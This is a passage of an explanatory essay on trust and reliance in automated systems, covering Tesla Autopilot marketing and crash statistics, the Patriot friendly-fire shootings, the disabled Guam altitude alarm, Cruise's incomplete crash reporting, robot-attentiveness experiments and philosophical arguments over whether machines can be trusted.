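The Chamber's objection bears most directly on trust. It concerns whether a manufacturer must build in safeguards that its competitors don't have if it can foresee that drivers will stop paying attention. As far as public reports show, the appeals court had not ruled by early December 2026. The jury's 33% is a legal judgement about one crash, not an estimate of how much Autopilot contributes to crashes in general.

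With a better understanding of trust, Tesla could have foreseen that a hand on the wheel would become a poor sign of attention, and that warnings designed for careful new owners would not keep them attentive once they grew confident. That foresight would not have helped Autopilot recognise a turning lorry, but it might have prevented some crashes, mainly among the 59 in which the hazard was in view for five seconds or more. In most of the others, an alert driver could at least have reduced the speed of the impact. These benefits assume that a better check on attention would have kept drivers alert, and the recall, which might have tested that assumption, has not yet produced a clear answer.

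### The Patriot shootings

People can also misplace their trust in a system when they are paying close attention. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In both cases, the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.

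Konaev and colleagues include highly automated missile defence among the US military's older intelligent systems, in which people kept the authority to use lethal force. The Patriot crew had that authority and still shot down the Tornado. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the Patriot's computer identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and so as a threat to the battery itself. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

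The inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery's crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The crew also had little other information, because the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived and the Tornado was probably not sending the signal that identifies an aircraft as friendly.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and observed that a largely automatic system with trusting operators suits a heavy missile attack. In the Iraq war, however, Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. Almost a third of the reported missiles would be friendly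 aircraft, so an operator could be wrong to trust those reports even though the system classified 99.99% of sorties correctly.

The crew learned to overtrust the system in training, as a matter of policy, rather than through months of easy work, as an Autopilot driver might. The people who set that policy could have taught operators how often the system's label would be wrong in a sky full of friendly aircraft, and what to check before firing. This might have saved the Tornado, though a crew that waits for more evidence may be killed if the missile is real. Better training would not have fixed the criteria for classifying missiles, which the inquiry also blamed for being too broad for Iraq, or the fault in the Tornado's identification signal.

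### The alarm at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill while approaching Guam at night in the rain. *Boeing 747-300*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, records that 228 of the 254 people on board died.

Air traffic controllers at Guam had a computer program, the minimum safe altitude warning, that was supposed to alert them when an aircraft flew too low. It gave no warning on the night of the accident. Investigators found that the program was ignoring almost all of Guam's airspace. This "was neither a fluke nor a malfunction", according to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a record from the US accident investigation board's files. Staff had deliberately made the program ignore that airspace to get rid of nuisance alarms.

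The program had covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles. New software introduced in February 1995 silenced it everywhere except in a ring between 54 and 55 miles out. That left about 3.6% of the original area, far from the airport. The staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to this as a temporary measure, but nobody could find a record of the agreement. Inspectors noted in July 1995 that the alarm was off but did not require anyone to act. The next version of the software, in April 1996, kept the same setting.

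This is disuse by an organisation, which had stopped trusting an alarm and built that distrust into the software. The change remained after the reasons for it had gone, so the controllers on duty two years later could not undo it by trusting the alarm more.

The FAA's *Findings* (2022) reports the investigators' conclusion that a working alarm would have gone off about 64 seconds before the crash. They judged this long enough for the approach controller to alert the tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to climb.

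They attributed the accident mainly to the crew's errors rather than the missing alarm. The captain, who was tired, had not briefed the approach properly and descended too early, and the other two crew members failed to challenge him soon enough. A separate cockpit warning system did work, and the first officer responded by calling for the captain to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react in time. The captain also seems to have been confused about whether a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was working, although the crew had enough information to know that it was out of service and to ignore it. The accident may therefore have involved too little trust in one instrument and too much in another.

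Leaving the alarm as it was would not have been safe either, because after so many false alarms the controllers might have ignored the one for flight 801. Anyone who understood this would have set a deadline for correcting the nuisance alarms and named someone to check on it, rather than switching the alarm off. The alarm had been silent for about two and a half years, but the FAA adjusted the settings and had it working again only 17 days after the crash. It still gave about 18 false alarms a day.

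## How is the idea of trust misused on purpose?

The staff at Guam wanted to get rid of a nuisance, and the Army was presumably preparing its Patriot crews for a heavy missile attack. These were errors, and nobody gained from the misplaced trust. In other cases, a company benefits by making people trust its system more without changing it. The company can choose a flattering name or a favourable statistic, leave something out of an accident report, or make a robot behave as though it cares.

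Such a practice doesn't prove bad faith. A marketing team may believe its own slogan, and engineers may publish a statistic because it is the only one their cars record. Researchers can test whether a practice raises trust without raising trustworthiness, but they can't easily test whether anyone intended that effect. Courts and regulators have established intent in only a few cases.

### Names

People often hear a product's name before they know anything else about it. In Lee and See's terms, a name is evidence of purpose, because it suggests what the designers built the machine to do. NHTSA objected to "Autopilot" because the word suggests the driver is not in control, which invites overtrust. Rival carmakers generally use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver and the car work together.

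The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested whether names affect what drivers believe. According to *What's in a name*, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers in 2018. They gave each driver two of five system names, chosen at random, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was on. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with at most 33% for any other system. More drivers also thought each of the other activities would be safe with Autopilot than with any other system.

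About 800 people answered for each name, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The answers also did not match what the systems could do. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five that let drivers take their hands off the wheel without triggering a warning, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet at most a third of the people asked about it thought taking their hands off the wheel would be safe.

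Tesla objected that the survey did not represent people who had used Autopilot. The criticism is fair, because few of the drivers had experience with any such system, and owners also learn from driving the car and from its warnings. In a survey of about 600 regular users that IIHS published in 2022, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Autopilot no longer had the highest share, so for owners the design of a system may matter more than its name. Different kinds of people also buy Cadillacs, Teslas and Nissans, which could account for some of the difference.

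In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity set up by the American motoring club AAA, introduced the same system to two groups of drivers under different names. One group was told it was called "AutonoDrive" and given a briefing that stressed its strengths, while the other was told it was called "DriveAssist" and given a briefing that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system. Because the briefings differed as well as the names, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the name. Real marketing combines names and messages in much the same way.

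### What California decided

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) lists the wording the DMV objected to, including "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this statement or when the DMV issued its decision.

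An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found both names misleading and unlawful. In December, the DMV adopted those findings, which cover intent as well as effect. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, which describes the name "Autopilot" as part of an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" as "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

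Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla's lawyers defended the company by pointing to many disclosures telling drivers to supervise the car. They also argued that "capabilities" meant what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. The judge rejected a similar argument about the website's wording because Tesla had written it in the present tense. Tesla also argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. If that were true, buyers could not have learned from the name what they were paying for.

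The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

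Tesla therefore complied with an order rather than settling the case. It also sued to overturn the ruling, complaining that it had been baselessly portrayed as a fraud, according to Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla argued everyone who bought or used the features had to see "clear and repeated statements" that the car could not drive itself. Tesla added that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and relied mainly on one law professor.

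David Harkey, the president of IIHS, acknowledged in 2019 that Tesla's manual calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but said the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody". Tesla's point about witnesses is stronger as a criticism of the evidence on trust. A judge can find a name misleading by comparing it with what the car does, without showing how many buyers believed the name or whether they drove less carefully because of it.

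### Who saw the claim?

In another case, the outcome of an appeal depended on who had seen Tesla's claims. A group of California buyers allege that Tesla misled them into paying extra for software that doesn't work. They point to a statement on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In its August 2025 *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel*, a federal court in San Francisco allowed them to sue as a group. The judge thought it likely that thousands of buyers had been exposed to the claim.

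The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before the purchase. They did not decide whether Tesla's claims were false. The lawsuit is still pending, and Tesla denies the allegations.

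In 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in a fatal crash. Tesla settled the lawsuit over the crash in September 2026, avoiding a trial in which a jury might have considered its marketing (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). The claim that this marketing misled drivers therefore remains an allegation.

### "Tesla Assisted Driving"

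In October 2026 Tesla renamed its "Full Self-Driving" system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible for the car. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla offered the new name during talks in September, as part of a deal in which Germany would support approval of the system across the European Union.

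Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Dutch regulators approved Tesla's system in April but stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving". In the United States, Tesla still sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

Researchers could now ask German and American drivers what they expect of the system under its two names. The comparison would be imperfect, because the version the Dutch approved is more restrictive than the American one. The rest of the marketing has also hardly changed. On its German website, Tesla still promises that the car will drive people "almost anywhere" under their supervision and describes the system as "7x safer" than human drivers.

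### Safety figures

According to a footnote on the German site, "7x safer" is relative to an estimated US average, which may be a poor guide to German roads. The slogan also compares the system with human drivers, although a human driver supervises it, so any difference reflects what the driver and the software achieve together.

Tesla's safety figures also depend on which crashes it counts. According to NHTSA, the company typically publishes miles driven per crash in which an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, goes off. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles and has 100 police-recorded crashes, of which 18 set off an airbag, in line with the national share. It would have driven 500,000 miles per police-recorded crash, but about 2.8 million miles per crash that set off an airbag.

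| Crashes counted | Number | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes that police record | 100 | 500,000 |
| Only those in which an airbag goes off | 18 | 2.8 million |

The second count makes the same driving look 5.6 times safer. This does no harm if both sides of a comparison use it, but for years Tesla's quarterly safety reports did not use it for both. At the end of 2020, for example, Tesla reported one crash for every 3.45 million miles driven on Autopilot, alongside a national average of one every 484,000 miles. The national figure included crashes of every severity.

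Autopilot therefore looked about seven times safer than the average. If only 18% of the national crashes set off an airbag, the average would be one such crash every 2.7 million miles, and Autopilot would look only about 1.3 times safer. This correction is rough. The national figure also counts a collision between two cars as one crash, which makes the average car look safer than it is and so understates Autopilot's advantage.

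The type of road matters too. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, compared Autopilot with Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on, so both used the same kind of count. The crash rate first seemed 43% lower with Autopilot, but the difference fell to 10% when he allowed for the greater share of Autopilot driving on motorways. When he also allowed for drivers' ages, Autopilot's rate was 11% higher, though this last figure is uncertain because he had to borrow some of his data from other studies.

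There is a reasonable case for counting airbag deployments, because a car can record them without anyone's judgement, whereas drivers often don't report minor bumps. Tesla also disclosed how it counted. NHTSA pointed out the gaps in the data but did not accuse the company of choosing the measure to deceive.

Investors accused Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of misrepresenting the safety and capability of the company's technology between 2019 and 2023. The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit because they had not adequately alleged that the statements were false. So nobody has established that the safety figures were meant to mislead, but a reader who took the comparison at face value would have trusted Autopilot too much.

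### What Cruise left out

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres at up to seven miles an hour. A human driver had caused the initial collision, but the dragging was a failure of Cruise's software.

Cruise first said publicly that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, and left out the dragging. The company showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began. In meetings with officials from several agencies the next day, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, the full video over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise then sent NHTSA a written report that also omitted it. The California DMV later said it had not been shown the part of the video with the dragging.

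The penalties arrived over the next 13 months.

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly for misrepresenting safety information |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine |

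Cruise admitted mistakes but denied planning to deceive anyone. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with the DMV and NHTSA. Staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and hostility towards regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

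In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. The prosecutors agreed to put the criminal case on hold as long as the company met certain conditions. No jury considered the case, but a company's own admission is strong evidence of intent. The admission covers the written report, so it doesn't settle what the staff intended when they played the video.

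Withholding information, unlike giving a system a flattering name, removes evidence that people could use to correct their trust. Regulators who knew only about the first impact could reasonably have concluded that the robotaxi had performed as well as it could in a crash someone else caused.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors, Cruise's owner, had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in the state. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market.

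### A robot that pays attention

Designers can also raise trust through the way a robot behaves. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested whether a robot could make up for poor work by being attentive. Eighty students each took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help decipher a coded message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

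For half of the students, the dog found useful cubes. For the others, it found only one useful cube and otherwise picked irrelevant cubes or found nothing. The researchers also varied how the dog behaved during the student's turn. The attentive dog followed the student closely, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

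The students then worked on nine visual puzzles, picking the missing shape in a pattern from four possible answers. For each puzzle, the dog first stood beside one of the answers. It was wrong on five puzzles, all among the harder ones, and the researchers counted how often each student chose the same wrong answer.

Students whose dog had searched badly copied its wrong answers more often if the dog was attentive than if it was inattentive (p = 0.05). Those with the attentive dog copied about as often as students whose dog had searched well. The pattern was clearer in the questionnaire, which measured "cognitive trust", the belief that the robot is reliable and capable. Attentiveness had a larger overall effect on the scores (F = 34.0) than competence did (F = 6.8). In interviews, 68% of the students with an attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with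 30% of those whose dog was neither attentive nor competent.

Some students took the dog's attention as a sign of sophistication. Others sympathised with it, and one said, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time". Neither reaction was a good reason to expect the right answer to a puzzle.

The behavioural result is less certain than the questionnaire result. It barely reached statistical significance, and each group had only about 20 students, too few to show that the attentive, incompetent dog was trusted as much as a competent one. Some matching answers may also have been the students' own mistakes, although this should have affected all the groups similarly. The students lost nothing by being wrong, and nobody told them which answers were right, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last once they saw the dog fail.

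The researchers recommend the technique, though nobody has accused them of deceiving people for gain, and they explained the experiment to the students afterwards. They give the example of a warehouse robot arm that leans towards a worker, looks at them and makes cheerful gestures, which could maintain the worker's trust even if the arm makes occasional errors. They argue that this would be especially useful for robots that learn from people, because workers who give up on a robot early will never help it improve.

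That defence is reasonable if the errors are harmless and the robot does improve. The same argument supports apologies after a failure, and it has the same limit, because cheerful gestures raise trust whether or not the robot is trustworthy. A worker who is rightly wary of an arm that drops heavy boxes would be safer if it did nothing to win back their trust. A designer could instead make the arm lean towards the worker only when its sensors had detected them, which would give the worker a useful cue rather than what Atkinson and Clark call puppetry.

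### "Trustworthy AI" as a label

The word "trustworthy" can also reassure people. In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The same month, one of the experts, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He accused companies of encouraging ethical debates to distract the public and delay binding rules. Critics call this "ethics washing".

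If Metzinger is right, the label "trustworthy AI" works because a company can adopt it without passing a test. The guidelines were voluntary, and companies could fill in the accompanying checklist themselves, with no pass mark to meet. A customer who heard that a product followed guidelines for trustworthy AI might assume that someone independent had tested it.

Metzinger's main evidence was how the guidelines were drafted. He and a colleague had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He reported that members from industry and others objected to the term, and the published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead. This is one participant's account, and a compromise in a large committee doesn't show that anyone was trying to mislead the public. Metzinger himself considered the guidelines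 the best in the world at the time.

The drafters' reply is partly in the guidelines, which state that they do not replace regulation. They require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and they recommend early and repeated testing, including by "red teams" that try to break the system. Two months later, the same group recommended banning the large-scale scoring of individuals. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 banned some forms of social scoring and required testing and documentation for high-risk systems. The guidelines therefore did not prevent binding rules, though nobody can know whether those rules would have come sooner without the guidelines.

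Legislation has not settled what "trustworthy" means. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2023, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, that it treated AI as trustworthy if experts judged its risks acceptable. People may have good reasons to distrust a system that meets this standard, for example if they bear the risks while someone else gets the benefits.

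## Is "trust" the right word for relying on a machine?

Metzinger also considered the phrase "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025). Several philosophers agree that people cannot trust a machine, however well it works. In their view, a hospital worker who says she trusts the medicine robot only relies on it.

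Philosophers use "reliance" more broadly than engineers, who mean the act of letting a machine do something. To a philosopher, the worker also relies on the robot when she plans her afternoon assuming the medicines will arrive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what.

### Betrayal and disappointment

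In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier proposed that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will. One of her examples is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his routine had nothing to do with them.

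People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on fear of the security guards to deter other shoppers from poisoning the food, but this isn't trust, because a frightened person may still wish them harm.

These examples are about people. The encyclopedia adds an alarm clock, which may disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray them. The argument about machines then goes like this:

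1. Someone we trust can betray us or let us down, but something we merely rely on can only disappoint us.
2. To betray us or let us down, the other party must be capable of good will towards us.
3. Machines are not capable of good will.
4. Therefore we can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

Many philosophers doubt that trust requires good will, since we seem to trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. Some therefore replace good will with a moral commitment or a sense of duty. This explains how we can trust strangers, but not how we could trust a robot, which has no commitments either.

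Philosophers also tend to simplify the first premise. Baier wrote that the trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The paper *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignore the possibility of being let down. A climber whose partner drops the rope has reason to feel let down but not betrayed, because the partner wasn't disloyal. So a machine might only need to be able to let us down to count as something we can trust.

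### Ryan's argument about AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies Baier's distinction to AI by comparing three accounts of trust. All three require confidence that the other party will do the job, belief in their competence, and vulnerability to what they do. The "rational" account requires nothing more. The "affective" account adds the other party's good will, and the "normative" account adds their commitment to doing what they ought to do.

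AI can satisfy the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes only reliance. One of his examples is a sexist boss who behaves decently towards the women he employs, but only because he worries about the legal consequences of mistreating them. They can predict his behaviour, but they would hardly say they trust him. The argument is therefore:

1. To trust someone, we must expect them to act out of good will or a moral commitment to us.
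2. Only a being with feelings can act out of good will, and only a being that can bear moral responsibility can honour a commitment.
3. AI has no feelings and cannot bear moral responsibility.
4. Therefore we can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.

Ryan would call any trust in a robot misplaced, even if better engineering let it deliver every batch on time for ten years.

By Ryan's standard, much of the research on trust in automation is about reliance rather than trust. Lee and See's definition of trust requires uncertainty and vulnerability, but not good will or duty. Someone who prefers their definition can reject Ryan's first premise and still agree with him about everything a robot lacks, so the dispute is partly about which attitude should be called "trust".

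Ryan also discusses a case imagined by another philosopher, Tavani. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital, but the robot chauffeur in his self-driving car refuses to run a red light. He feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him. Ryan counts this as only disappointment. In Baier's wording, however, feeling let down is a sign of trust, so Tavani at least reacted like someone who had trusted the robot.

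### Who answers for the machine?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *No One Should Trust AI*, defines trust as a relationship between peers, which rules out trust between people and software. This definition is doubtful, since patients trust surgeons and children trust their parents. But Bryson has another argument that does not depend on it:

1. People need trust only when they cannot know what to expect or hold anyone to account.
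2. Engineers can build AI systems so that people know how likely the systems are to do a task, and can trace any harm to the humans responsible.
3. Therefore nobody should need to trust an AI system.

Bryson's evidence is that within a week of every death caused by a driverless car, the world knew what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. In a later case, Cruise's staff knew within a day that their robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, but the company left this out of its report. A machine's records help outsiders only if its maker has to disclose them.

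People are still vulnerable when they know the odds of failure. A worker who knows that five deliveries in 100 fail still has to decide whether to risk sending this one.

Bryson is also concerned about blame. With a step that Ryan makes more explicit, the argument is:

1. When an AI system causes harm, someone must answer for it.
2. Legal penalties work because people suffer when they lose money, status or freedom, and nobody can build an AI system that feels such losses as people do.
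3. Therefore the people and companies behind the system must answer for the harm.
4. Talk of trusting AI suggests that the system itself could answer for it, which helps those people and companies avoid blame.
5. Therefore we should not talk of trusting AI.

Bryson warns that an AI system with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company". That is a strong reason not to give machines legal responsibility, but neither writer gives evidence for the claim about the word "trust". Researchers could test that claim by giving two groups crash reports that are identical except that one says "trusted the car" and the other says "relied on the car", then asking each group whom they blame.

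### Does trust have to be mutual?

Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, are a group of social scientists and roboticists who describe trust as a mutual commitment. The trusted person has a duty to honour the trust, and the person who trusts has duties too, such as not constantly checking up on the other. Either can complain if the other falls short. But it would be odd to say to a robot, "Treat me the way I deserve to be treated!" They argue that:

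1. Trust between people requires commitments on both sides, the possibility of betrayal, deference to the other's judgement, and the ability to make moral demands.
2. People's relationships with robots meet none of these conditions.
3. Therefore researchers who say they study trust in robots may really be studying something else.

Some researchers write that a sociologist could call it a category error to say that people trust machines. In their view, robotics has kept the word "trust" only by reducing it to a one-way relation, from the person to the robot.

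The requirement that trust involve deference conflicts with calibration. Wacquez and colleagues take this requirement from the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who holds that when we rely on people we remain the judge of their actions, but when we trust them we let them judge ours. He adds that we cannot trust a person while distrusting them in some respects. A worker who sends the robot alone on short trips but not on long rounds would therefore not trust it at all, although Lee and See would consider her trust well calibrated.

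Schäfer, Esterbauer and Kubicek (2024), in *Trusting robots*, see no problem with one-way trust. They adapt Mayer and colleagues' model of trust from management research, in which one person can trust another who does not trust them back. On this model, people can trust a robot even though it cannot trust them.

Baier's work supports the view that trust can run one way between people. A passenger who falls asleep on a train trusts the strangers nearby, who have promised nothing and may not notice. But this does not show that a person can trust a machine, because those strangers could choose to rob the passenger. Mayer and colleagues also limited their definition of trust to parties whom the trusting person sees as acting by their own will.

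### A real attitude, fitting or not

Another reply is that people do respond to machines as if they trusted them. In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) argue that people naturally see human qualities in things they deal with repeatedly, and that telling them not to trust robots won't stop them.

Ryan can accept this and still call the trust misplaced. Someone who fears a harmless spider is really afraid. Similarly, a person who trusts a robot as they would a friend really does trust it, whether or not the robot is a suitable thing to trust in that way. Psychologists can study that trust, and designers have to allow for it.

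In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that one form of trust applies to objects. Someone who trusts the ground walks on it while thinking about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, the same person tests each step, and so relies on the ground without trusting it. People can also trust a climbing rope or an online calendar in this unquestioning way.

Nguyen accepts Baier's test and claims that objects can pass it. When a rope fails, climbers don't blame it morally, but they feel something much sharper than disappointment. They had come to treat the rope as part of their own abilities, so they feel betrayed by it, much as people feel betrayed by shaky hands or a failing memory.

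Nguyen's definition helps engineers distinguish trust from reliance. A worker who sends the robot off and watches its camera relies on it without trusting it, while a colleague who goes back to counting without thinking about it again trusts it. This kind of trust is dangerous when a system needs supervision, as Autopilot does.

Donati (2025) holds that people's dealings with autonomous agents are morally more complex than reliance on an inanimate object but are not "genuine" trust.

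### Trust in the people behind the machine

We could also keep the word "trust" but apply it to people. Carli and Najjar describe "translated trust", in which people trust a technology because they trust the experts behind it. Ryan does not object to trusting those experts or their companies. In his example, eBay's customers rely on its software but trust the company to protect them from fraud.

*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) similarly suggests that integrity may matter in the engineers and companies who build autonomous systems but not in the systems themselves. If the makers report honestly to regulators and other experts, the robot may not need to seem honest to its users.

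Nguyen replies that trusting an object is often separate from trusting its maker. A climber with an old rope needs to know whether it is still sound, and can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. The same is true of a robot with worn wheels. Makers of machine-learning systems may not understand how their own products work, so even honest makers can't tell users everything they need to know.

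### A tale of two teams

The choice of word matters to engineers mainly because it can change their goal. Suppose a hospital asks one team to increase nurses' trust in the medicine robot and another to make sure nurses rely on it appropriately. Suppose also that the robot succeeds on 95% of single-room trips but only 60% of longer rounds. Of every 100 deliveries, 60 are single-room trips and 40 are longer rounds, and nurses send the robot alone on half of each kind.

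The first team gives the robot a friendly voice and cheerful gestures, and nurses start sending it alone on 90% of all deliveries. The second team shows nurses the robot's record on each type of route, and these nurses send it alone on 90% of single-room trips but only 10% of longer rounds. We can compare the results using the scoring rules from Mangalindan's medicine-delivery experiment, in which a success earned 50 points, a failure lost 100 and steering by hand earned 30.

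| | Single-room trips alone | Longer rounds alone | All deliveries alone | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 | 2,575 |
| Team told to increase trust | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 90 | 2,235 |
| Team told to make reliance appropriate | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 58 | 3,515 |

The first team does worse than if it had left the robot alone. The second team does best, although total reliance rises only from 50 to 58 deliveries, and a trust questionnaire might not detect the change.

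The first team's goal would do less harm if the team pursued it by making the robot more reliable. Designers can also use the word "trust" without trying to raise it. *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots* (Hannibal and Weiss, 2022) describes an "instrumental view" in which designers aim for calibrated trust. A team with that goal would probably do much the same as the second team.

Carli and Najjar say designers should ask how much trust a robot needs and for what purpose, then aim for the minimum that lets people use the robot effectively and safely. They add that trying to increase trust for its own sake can amount to manipulation.

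### Trust in coding assistants

Research on AI coding assistants, which suggest or write software, often leaves the meaning of "trust" unclear. Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 papers that leading software engineering conferences and journals published between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of those defined it, and one used Lee and See's established model of trust.

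These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a paper that mentions trust in passing has little need to define it. But the review also sampled papers specifically about trust from several fields. Only one of the 13 from software engineering built on an established model, compared with 20 of 24 from information systems, a field that studies how organisations use computers.

Employees of companies that benefit when more people use these tools, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, co-wrote some of the earlier research. Some of it treats trust as the share of an assistant's suggestions that developers accept. This measure doesn't show whether they accept the right ones. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them correct. One developer accepts exactly those 80. Another accepts 80 at random, probably including about 16 bad ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but only the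 first relies on the assistant appropriately.

Developers may also accept code they doubt because they expect the company's tests to catch any mistakes. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering", since confidence in the tests replaces confidence in the assistant. If a bug gets through, reviewers, security staff or users often have to deal with it, perhaps after the developer has left the company. The developer may therefore feel little risk in accepting the code, even if the risk to others is high.

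### Relying on what we distrust

Some designers want to increase trust because they accept the slogan "no trust, no use". Devitt objects that people already "rely on systems they do not trust". People accept unreasonable privacy policies, knowing that a company may share their data, because they find its services too useful to give up. Baltes and colleagues note that many developers also use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust.

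Devitt suggests treating reliance as a measure of people's aversion to risk, with the system's trustworthiness as a significant part of it. This accounts for people whom the benefits tempt to use a system they distrust, but reliance also depends on what alternatives they have. In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a climber with nothing else to hold grabs the hand of a partner they doubt will hold on. This does not show that the climber is tolerant of risk, just as heavy use of a machine does not show that people trust it.

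## What can engineers specify instead of trust?

A hospital that deletes "operators shall trust the robot" from its contract still needs requirements that help staff use the robot where it works well and notice when it doesn't. For this, engineers can specify the robot's qualities, the staff's behaviour or the conditions in which staff and robot work together.

### Scoring the machine

The most direct substitute for trust is trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), from two international standards bodies, defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A hospital can write down what its nurses, pharmacists and patients expect of a robot and test it against each expectation, although nobody can test whether a robot is trustworthy in general.

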